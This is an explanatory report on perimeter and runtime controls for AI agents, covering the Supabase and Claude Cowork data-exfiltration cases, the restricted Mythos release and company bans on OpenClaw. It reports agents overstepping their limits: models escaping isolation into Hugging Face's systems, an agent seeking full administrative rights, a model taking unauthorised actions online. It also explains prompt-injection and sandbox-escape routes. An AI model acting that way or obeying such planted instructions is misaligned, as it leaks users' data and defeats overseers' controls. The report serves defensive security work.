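# Perimeter controls and runtime behavioural controls for deployed AI agents

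## What perimeter and runtime controls are, and the failures they are meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. It makes a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command or reading a file, then takes in the result and chooses the next step. Companies now give agents access to code repositories, customer records and cloud accounts, and they use two broad kinds of control to limit what the agents can do there.

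A perimeter control is a limit that the organisation sets before the run, such as restricting an agent to three approved network addresses. Perimeter controls determine which agents may run, on which machines, and which files and network addresses they can reach, regardless of an action's purpose. A runtime behavioural control checks a particular action when the agent attempts it, using the action's content, origin or context. For example, it might pause an outgoing email until a person has read it.

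### One agent, one support ticket

Suppose an agent handles customer support. It reads a ticket, looks up the customer's account in a database and sends a reply. The organisation can intervene at seven points.

| Control | What it settles | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Whether anyone may use this model or agent at all | Test results, documentation, a named owner |
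| Device policy | Which company machines may run it, and which folders it may open there | The machine and its user |
| Sandbox (an isolated environment) | Which files and processes the agent can reach as it works | The resource it asks for |
| Egress allowlist | Which network destinations it may contact | The destination |
| Credential | Which records it may read or change | The account it logs in with, and sometimes the particular record |
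| Tool-call check | Whether this query or this reply goes ahead | The content of the call, the earlier steps, the origin of the data |
| Human approval | The same question, put to a person | What that person sees and understands |

Credentials can be either perimeter or runtime controls. A database account with full access to every table is part of the perimeter. A capability token grants specific actions on specific resources, such as one lookup on one customer's record. It works as a runtime control because the database has to check the contents of each request.

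The ticket task resembles a real attack that General Analysis demonstrated in mid-2025, in which a support ticket could leak a private table from a database hosted by Supabase. Willison (2025) describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An attacker files a ticket containing instructions to read a table of access tokens and post the contents as a new message in the same ticket. A developer then asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor connects to the database with a credential exempt from row-level security, the rules that confine each user to certain rows. If the assistant follows the ticket's instructions, it uses only access that the developer granted, and the attacker can open the ticket and read the tokens.

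Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says the company knew of no customer who had lost data this way, and reviews its safeguards. Read-only mode stops the agent from writing to the ticket, which is how the attacker got the data out, but a misled agent can still put personal data into its answer. Limiting the agent to one project leaves everything inside that project exposed. Approving each tool call helps as long as the developer reads the prompt, but Supabase expects fatigue to set in and warns that part of a call may be off-screen. The company had also wrapped query results in warnings against following embedded commands and had tried classifiers, and both reduced the risk without removing it. Its final advice was never to connect an agent to production data, which is a perimeter control. This removes the data an attacker could steal, but it also rules out the support task,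 which needs live customer records, so the advice suits software developers much better than help desks.

### What a decision depends on

Perimeter and runtime controls may both be active throughout a run, so timing alone does not distinguish them. A firewall inspects traffic continuously, but it allows or blocks that traffic based on its destination, whether the agent is sending an order number or a password.

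Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, put the difference in a formula. They write a policy as a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P the path of steps it has taken so far, s the action it now proposes (including the input to that action), and Σ a shared record of what other agents have done. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a reduced case: the function returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it is not, and it ignores the path, the input and the shared record.

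On the support task, access control allows both the database query and the email, because the agent needs both. A list of permitted actions leaves out what the agent has already done, which a policy that uses the path can take into account. In one example from Kaptein and colleagues, the policy labels each data source by sensitivity, records the highest level the agent has touched, and scores any outgoing message by dividing that level by the maximum. On a scale up to 4, an agent that has read a level-3 record gets 0.75 for its next external email, while an agent that has read only public help pages gets 0. The organisation chooses the score at which to block the message or call for a person. Where several policies apply, the scheme combines their scores as one minus the product of (1 − π), where π is each policy's score, so 0.75 and 0.2 give 0.8. This formula assumes the policies are independent,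 but two rules about the same email may well not be. The scheme is a concept that has not been tested in experiments, and someone still has to assign the sensitivity levels.

A per-action check can also turn into a perimeter check if the system runs it only once. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical ticket agent whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component that the organisation has added. The agent still relies on the "allow" decisions stored at start-up, and it calls account-management functions that should require a fresh check every time. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

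Some controls are both perimeter and runtime controls. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a proxy at its network boundary that allows requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that session's credential, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The proxy applies a fixed rule, as a firewall does, but it also checks the contents of each request.

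The families also depend on each other. A runtime check protects only against actions that pass through it. Security engineers call the requirement that every action do so complete mediation. An agent that can write code may be able to call a database directly, bypassing the tool that contains the check. Kaptein and colleagues concede that their scheme assumes the agent stays inside the governed environment. The sandbox and the network rules are meant to keep it there.

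### How agents go wrong

In a *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in content the agent reads redirect it from the user's task. One example is the ticket containing instructions for Cursor to copy out a table of tokens. The Australian guidance describes a broader pattern, the "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted, highly privileged agent to act for them.

Some failures start with the user's own instructions. One is *misuse* by a malicious user. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. A deceived user can do the same damage in good faith. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, running an internal exercise, tricked an employee into launching the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with a prompt that asked for the employee's cloud credentials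 among routine set-up steps. The agent sent them out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's engineers call this a direct prompt injection. For defence it resembles misuse, because a check for departures from the user's instructions will find none.

An *honest error* is a mistake about the facts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the closest matching name on a computing cluster, and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. *Scope overreach* is the use of legitimate access for purposes outside the assignment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing, sought a role with full administrative control. Overreach can look like an honest error from outside, but the agent has understood the goal and gone beyond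 what it was authorized to do.

In a *containment breach*, an agent or an attacker defeats a control and gains access that nobody granted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a breach in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during internal security tests, bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

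In a *composite violation*, an agent combines permitted steps to produce a forbidden outcome without a breach. The research firm Forrester gives a simple example in *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, where policy caps each transaction at $1,000 and an agent with a $5,000 payment to make sends five transfers of $1,000.

The last class is the *control fault*, in which someone has misconfigured a control or switched it off, or the control silently fails to apply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, describes an example. Claude Code once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly exempted ping, a network test that can carry stolen secrets inside an address lookup.

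One incident can fall into several classes. The ping exemption did no harm until a prompt injection hidden in a code file exploited it. The cause may not matter when the aim is only to stop an action, since a command that deletes a shared database is worth blocking whether an attacker planted it or the agent misjudged which database it had open. It matters more when deciding where a defender should look. Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and divides an agent system into seven layers, including the agent's memory, its tools and its messages to other agents. Chu argues that a control reading only one layer adds nothing against an attack whose payload lies wholly in another, because the payload changes nothing in the layer the control reads and so cannot change how the control behaves.

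That holds for filters that detect malicious text, but less well for limits on outcomes, because an attack that starts in one layer usually has effects in others. The poisoned ticket enters through a tool's output, but data bound for an attacker's server still has to cross the network, where a block on unknown destinations stops it even if nobody has noticed the ticket. In the Supabase demonstration, the data left through the ticket itself, so a network block would not have stopped it.

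### Fixed rules and checks that sometimes miss

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule and always gives the same answer to the same input. A probabilistic check gets some cases wrong. Its false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the fraction of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless actions it blocks.

Claude Code's automatic review, in which a second model judges a tool call before it runs, illustrates both. When Anthropic introduced it, the reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17 percent of dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. The miss rate is based on only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. People can miss far more. In a later Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each met one dangerous command among their approval prompts, and 13.6 percent of them stopped it,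 compared with 89 percent for the automatic reviewer. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the gap between the testers and the reviewer is too wide for bias to explain all of it.

Even when a single attack rarely works, an attacker who can keep trying is also more likely to succeed eventually. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time, while attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5 to 6 percent of the time. An attacker can make many attempts against an agent that reads thousands of tickets.

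Fixed rules, by contrast, can fail while working exactly as written, as the $1,000 cap and the ping exemption did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still argues against giving a language model the final decision on which actions to allow, because no precise specification exists of what the model should refuse, so nobody can prove that it will refuse it. The paper also accepts that translating an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" into a formal rule is an unsolved problem. An organisation therefore often has to choose between a model that can partly interpret "sensitive" but sometimes errs, and a rule that applies a cruder test with perfect consistency.

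Both perimeter and runtime controls can be deterministic or probabilistic. Information-flow tracking is a runtime control that labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, then applies fixed rules to each action to block forbidden flows. A release decision, at the outer edge of the perimeter, usually relies on tests that sample a model's behaviour and can miss behaviour outside the sample.

### Stopping an action or finding it afterwards

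Prevention requires a check that runs before an action takes effect, while detection relies on records of what has already happened. Kaptein and colleagues rank prevention higher but note that a company renting someone else's agent may have to rely on detection, because the supplier may provide logs but no way to interrupt a step.

Detection is particularly weak for agents because their harmful actions often leave ordinary-looking records. Anthropic's engineers write that once a poisoned document has steered an agent into sending data out, the log contains just "a successful, authorized API call". The Australian guidance makes the same point about confused deputies, whose actions appear in the audit trail under a trusted name. Even when the activity is strange enough to notice, an alert may come late. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's alert went off on July 19, days after its agents first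 entered Hugging Face's systems.

This matters more when nobody can undo the action. Claude Code's automatic review lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review those edits through version control. An email full of customer data can't be taken back once it is sent. For the support agent, it would be sensible to check replies before they are sent and review routine lookups afterwards in the logs, though a long series of lookups can add up to a composite violation.

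### Where to put the weight

Anthropic's engineers argued in May 2026 for containing the agent through its environment first and steering the model's behaviour second. By steering they mean prompts, training and classifiers, which are only part of runtime control as defined above. Better training makes failures rarer, but the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, grows as agents become more capable and receive more access. The engineers therefore want a hard cap on it. In the phishing exercise, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect, whereas a block on the outgoing request would have worked regardless of who had asked for it. The engineers accept that a compromised agent can still damage whatever lies inside its boundary, which for the support agent includes the customer records.

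Forrester argued in August 2026 that most companies govern the systems around an agent but not the agent's conduct. In its view, identity controls limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Forrester counts even human approval as a control on the surroundings, because an agent can choose which facts the approver sees. It wants companies to add checks on the agent's plan or behaviour where they can. Its argument rests on five hypothetical tests, and Forrester admits that no vendor yet passes all of them and that a third-party agent may not expose a plan to check.

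*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which first appeared in May 2026, argues that engineers should treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats any program, and enforce the rules outside it. This is close to Anthropic's view but requires more of runtime controls, which must govern every action and also where information may go once the agent has legitimately read it. The July 2026 incident gives some support to the objection that a capable enough model will break out of any containment. The paper replies that the incident exposed gaps in enforcement, in particular a shared software-package service that made internet requests on the agents' behalf, and that containment itself remains sound. But someone could say the same after any breach, because whatever the agents got through can be called a gap. The reply will be more persuasive once engineers have built a boundary without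 such gaps and a capable model has failed to get out.

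## Deciding which agents may run: Claude Mythos Preview's restricted release and company bans on OpenClaw

Deployment gating means deciding whether a model or agent may be released or used at all, and by whom. Keeping a capable model from running is one way to avoid relying on a boundary it might break. A supplier can do this by choosing its customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. An employer can do it by choosing what staff may install, as several did a few weeks earlier when they banned OpenClaw from their machines.

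### A model for selected organisations

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, only to chosen organisations and did not plan a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to use them first.

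The launch group was Anthropic and eleven others, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By June the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That month Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

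Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Arab News' summary of that report, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), says they had not used it for cybersecurity, a claim that rests on an anonymous source and documents that Bloomberg saw. The summary also quotes Anthropic as saying that it was investigating possible access through an outside vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The investigation was still open when these reports appeared. If the reports are right, people rather than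 an agent got past the restriction, which depended on the access controls at Anthropic's vendors.

### How far ahead the model was

The case for restricting Mythos Preview depends partly on how much it added to what attackers could already get. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Sceptics who argued that the two models were about equal were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

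Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Recorded high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, mostly for this kind of searching, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited software library that several AI scanners had already examined. Epoch AI concludes that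 the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

This pattern gives the restriction some support, because defenders can repair a flaw without a working exploit. Those excluded from Mythos Preview could therefore still get much of the benefit from older public models. Excluded attackers lost access to the model that was clearly ahead at building the exploits they need. The older models did give defenders more false alarms to sort through, which is a real burden for a small volunteer project.

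The advantage was also temporary. A seven-month lead over the trend in April means the trend would reach the same level around November 2026. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The value of the head start therefore depends on how many of those 10,000 flaws the partners and software maintainers fixed in time.

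### From one restricted model to several levels of access

On June 9 Anthropic released its next model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says the underlying model is the same, but Fable 5 is open to everyone and has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen its use. They look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. A flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. Mythos 5 has no cyber safeguards and initially went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber safeguards.

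For most users, then, a runtime check replaced exclusion. On June 9, Anthropic said its new safeguards were strong enough for a general release. A week earlier, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours testing the new ones without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour, though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

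Within three days, the US government had restricted the arrangement. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government responded on June 12 with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and that Fable 5 returned on July 1.

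Anthropic's own tests found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, attackers could get elsewhere most of what the suspension denied them. Anthropic's improved classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

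Organisations now apply for access to the less restricted models. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which vets security teams, previously covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October 2026 Anthropic reorganised the program into three levels of access and added Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI vets security researchers and organisations under a similar two-tier system.

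### Company bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then MoltBot, is open-source software for running a personal AI agent on one's own computer. Anyone can download it, so no supplier can choose who uses it, and an employer that objects to it has to impose its own restrictions.

Several companies restricted OpenClaw in early 2026. WIRED reported that Jason Grad, who runs a startup with 20 employees, told staff to keep the agent "off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts". The same report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, says a Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, presents this as a ban by Meta, but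 one executive's instruction to his own team does not establish a company-wide ban.

CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* is better evidence because it is a firm's own notice. It forbids staff to install or use OpenClaw on any company device or in any environment the company manages, including servers. The stated reason is that such tools act for the user, connecting to email and chat, reading and writing files, executing commands and installing extensions. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that government agencies and state-owned firms in China warned employees against installing OpenClaw on office devices.

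The instructions at Meta and at Grad's startup depend on employees obeying them. Other companies may have imposed technical restrictions, but the source is weak. *OpenClaw Got Banned. Here Is Why That Should Worry You*, a blog post by grith, which is about to sell security software for agents, says the South Korean firms Kakao, Naver and Karrot were restricting OpenClaw across their corporate networks, but doesn't explain how.

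There is also no good evidence on whether employees moved the agent to machines their employers do not manage. In the nearest case, according to the same blog post, a company called Dubrink bought a separate computer for OpenClaw and kept it disconnected from company systems. The employer chose this arrangement, so it is not evidence of secret use. The wording of a ban affects how easily people can get round it. The Meta instruction covered regular work laptops. Grad's also covered work accounts, so it applied to any employee who ran OpenClaw at home and connected it to their office email.

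### How device policy and an approved-agent list work

To enforce a ban by technical means, a company can check programs on its machines and check agents at the services they call. Device policy handles the machines:

1. The company enrols each laptop in a management system, which sends it a list of programs that may run.
2. When someone starts a program, the operating system compares it with the list, typically by the publisher's digital signature or by a fingerprint calculated from the file.
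3. If the program matches an entry, it starts. If not, the operating system blocks it.

A company can instead list only the programs it forbids. This is less disruptive, but the list is harder to keep current because OpenClaw has had three names and anyone can alter and rebuild its open-source code, which changes the program's fingerprint. A list of permitted programs also blocks unfamiliar agents, but an agent can still run as a script inside a general tool that developers need, such as Python. The same management settings can also limit which folders an approved agent may open.

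The services that agents connect to can enforce an approved-agent list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and recording that identity and the agent's permitted role in a trusted registry. Services then refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. A customer-support agent's entry might allow it to look up accounts and reply to tickets. An unregistered agent on an employee's home laptop could not reach the customer database, even though device policy does not cover that laptop.

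This fails when an agent logs in as the employee, because the login appears to come from a permitted person. A registry can't distinguish the two unless the agent has its own identity. Anthropic's engineers consider it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggest the answer may be a mixture.

### Why approval ages

Approval covers only what the reviewer saw at the time. A company can read the code of a tool installed on its own machines and stay on a fixed version, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time without changing its entry on the approved list. Anthropic's engineers therefore rely on continuing review for their own directory of connectors, which link an agent to outside services. They advise treating anything outside the directory as untrusted and trying it first on fake data.

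Even an audited connector that hasn't changed can deliver data that nobody has reviewed. In Anthropic's example, a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub passes its malware checks and works correctly, but the project description file it loads contains an attacker's instructions.

The model behind an approved agent can also change without the company doing anything. A company that approved Fable 5 for programming on June 9 got it back on July 1 with a classifier that flagged more routine coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8.

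Permissions go out of date in a similar way, as with the ticket agent that relied on "allow" decisions stored at start-up. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a procurement agent keeps the broad access it received at deployment, while other agents gradually come to trust its output. Nobody would have approved this combination, but it is never reviewed after the first day. An attacker who takes over one minor tool can then alter contracts and approve payments.

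### What the six agencies recommend

The guidance on adopting AI agents, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners released on May 1, treats admission as the first of several stages. It is advice rather than law. The main recommendations divide as follows:

| Subject | Before deployment | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Register each agent and refuse unlisted ones | Compare the registry with the agents actually running |
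| Tools | Approve specific tools and versions | Verify them again regularly and log their use |
| Access | Start with the minimum and widen it in phases | Check authorisation at every request |
| Human oversight | Decide which actions need approval and who owns the risk | Have a person approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records |
| Failures | Model likely threats and test a response plan | Monitor behaviour and reduce access when something goes wrong |

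The people who design or operate the system, never the agent itself, should decide when the agent needs approval. The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that guidance would rule out the support agent, as Supabase's advice did, however carefully the company had vetted it.

The agencies also acknowledge that existing pre-deployment evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that models may behave differently when tested. They say these limits make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Security therefore depends more on checks during operation. The guidance lists dozens of practices without ranking them or estimating their benefits, so it gives a small company little help in deciding which to pay for first.

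### What exclusion costs, and what it leaves

Restricting a capable model also keeps it from people who would use it well. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. In June, when about 200 organisations had the model, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The cautious safeguards on Fable 5 similarly limited scientists by sending most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

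Employers that ban an agent also lose the work it could do. Anthropic's engineers argue that this loss grows as agents take on jobs that once needed a person or a whole team. Anthropic sells agents, so it has reason to stress the point, but its own staff now routinely give agents enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year before. Dubrink's separate computer is a compromise that lets a company try an agent without exposing its systems, but the agent can do little of the company's real work there.

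Admission controls prevent every kind of failure by the agents and users they keep out, and nobody has to predict how an agent would go wrong. OpenClaw once began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment. A work laptop that cannot run OpenClaw is safe from that, whether the cause would have been an attacker's instructions or the agent's own mistake. The protection fails when people get around the restriction, as the forum users who gained access to Mythos Preview did.

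Admission controls do not rule out any class of failure for the agents and users they let in. They can also make failures more serious, because the organisations that qualify for Mythos 5 receive it without the cyber safeguards that protect everyone else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says the company was still developing safety practices for those partners, weeks after the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a British government test.

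## Isolation and network allowlists: data leaving Claude Cowork through an approved address

Once an organisation has let an agent in, it can still limit what the agent can reach. Claude Cowork is a useful case because Anthropic has published its design and an account of how data got out. Anthropic released it in January 2026 as an agent for everyday office work. Programmers can usually judge a command before approving it, but Anthropic did not expect office workers to do the same. It therefore wanted a boundary that would hold without anyone having to approve exceptions.

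### A separate machine inside the computer

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Software called a hypervisor, which Apple or Microsoft supplies with the operating system, keeps the two apart. Cowork's virtual machine has its own Linux kernel (the core program that controls files, processes and network connections), file system and list of running programs. Claude Code's lighter sandbox runs commands on the user's own kernel, so a single kernel flaw could let them escape the sandbox.

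Suppose a user connects a folder of loan documents. The virtual machine receives that folder, called the workspace, and Cowork's own settings folder. It is meant to have no access to the rest of the disk. The user's passwords and keys stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets only a temporary token with reduced rights. Outbound traffic goes through a proxy that checks each destination against an egress allowlist.

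Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. It has to work out where symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, lead before it checks their paths. Otherwise, a link inside the approved folder could take the agent outside it.

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that determines whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injection or a tired user can cause it to let a command run unsandboxed. Cowork had no such process, so no part of the system could exempt a command from isolation.

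### Why Anthropic moved the loop out

Under this arrangement, Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host computer and left code execution inside the virtual machine, so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the fault.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These programs connect the agent to other software on the same computer. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when it updated. Some had to run on the host anyway because they worked with databases or other programs there. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to enable.

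Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists other work that now happens on the host, including reading and writing files in connected folders and fetching web pages. Anthropic's own code, a permission system in the application, now restricts that work in place of the hypervisor. Anthropic's engineers warn that custom components are often the weakest part of a system.

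The virtual machine has also failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI got an agent out of the virtual machine on a Mac by combining a Linux kernel flaw with an overly broad connection to the host's files. Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, but the next version ran sessions in the cloud by default.

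A cloud session runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. All its traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the agent cannot reconfigure that proxy. The session's tokens expire within hours. The agent can reach a user's files only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. The tradeoff is that Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens. Existing desktop deployments can still run sessions locally, and The Next Web says those users remain exposed to the July escape unless they harden their settings.

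### Folder limits set by device policy

Users choose which folders to connect, so a careless choice can give the agent access to a whole archive. Administrators can prevent this with a device policy that lists the folders Cowork may open. Anthropic's *Enterprise configuration for Claude Desktop* lists the default as "Unrestricted", so the policy doesn't limit access until an administrator specifies the allowed folders.

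Owners of Enterprise accounts can also set folder limits centrally, without device-management software. If these limits conflict with the policy on a computer, the computer's policy takes precedence, even when it is looser. For example, if the IT department has allowed all of Documents on one laptop and the account owner later restricts everyone to a single project folder, Cowork can still open all of Documents on that laptop. The owner could easily believe that the restriction applies there too.

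The central setting's "Read only" option stops Claude's file tools from changing a folder, but in the desktop app's coding tab, commands and tool servers can still change that folder and reach other folders. The central limits are also tied to the company account, so they do not apply when an employee signs in with a personal one.

### The upload to an attacker's account

Cowork's allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, because the agent cannot work without it. The same API lets any Anthropic customer upload files to their own account.

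Security researcher Johann Rehberger had noticed this weakness before Cowork existed, in the feature that lets Anthropic's chat product run code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* says he reported it on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, then acknowledged on October 30 that this was a mistake. Rehberger suggested allowing the sandbox to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

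Anthropic launched Cowork without that repair. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could steal a user's files as a result. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property files and gives Cowork a document from the internet that contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asks for an analysis, Cowork follows the instructions and uploads a loan document to that account without ever asking for approval. The loan document contains financial figures and partial social security numbers.

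PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, Opus 4.5, a larger model that is better at resisting injections, also sent customer records to an attacker's account. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was preparing an update to the virtual machine.

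The agent stayed inside the virtual machine, and the network limits were in force. They would have stopped an upload to an unlisted server, as they would have in Anthropic's phishing exercise. The proxy let the file through because its destination was on the allowlist.

Claude repeatedly refused Rehberger's instructions during his tests and appeared to treat an unfamiliar account key as suspicious. Anthropic's engineers therefore seem to overstate the case when they write that the model had nothing anomalous to catch. Rehberger eventually got past the refusals, though, so they could not replace a fixed rule.

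### What one allowed domain permits

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. After the disclosure, its engineers described each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that allowing a domain lets the agent use every function it can reach there. Allowing Anthropic's interface had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that checks each request to its API for the session's own credential and rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell Cowork requests from other customers' requests. However, an agent that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the check.

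The details of a rule matter a lot. For example, a company's agent might need to download price lists from the company's account at a file-sharing service. Web requests have a method, usually GET to retrieve something and POST to send something. The company could allow any request to the service's domain, or only GET requests that carry the company's own credential.

| Request to the file-sharing service | Rule on destination | Rule on destination, account and method |
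|---|---|---|
| Download a price list from the company's account | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a stranger's public file while logged in as the company | Allowed | Allowed |
| Upload a report to the company's account | Allowed | Blocked by method |
| Post a public comment from the company's account | Allowed | Blocked by method |
| Upload a customer file with an attacker's key | Allowed | Blocked by account and method |

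The narrower rule blocks the route that PromptArmor used, but the agent can still read a stranger's file, which might contain an injection. If the agent later has to upload reports as well, the company must allow POST requests, and the agent can then put customer data in a public comment. The account check doesn't prevent this, because the comment comes from the company's own account. To allow uploads but block comments, the company would need a separate rule for each function of the service.

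In the Supabase demonstration, the agent would likewise have used the right service and credential to write stolen tokens into a ticket that the attacker could read. So a company also has to check who can see the result of each permitted action.

Some products already support parts of the narrower rule. The settings for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let developers restrict both domains and methods, as OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows. Anthropic offers Enterprise customers an account check called tenant restrictions. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells help with securing the product, explains how it works:

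1. The company's network proxy decrypts each request to Anthropic.
2. It adds a header listing the company's approved accounts.
3. Anthropic refuses the request if it comes from any other account.

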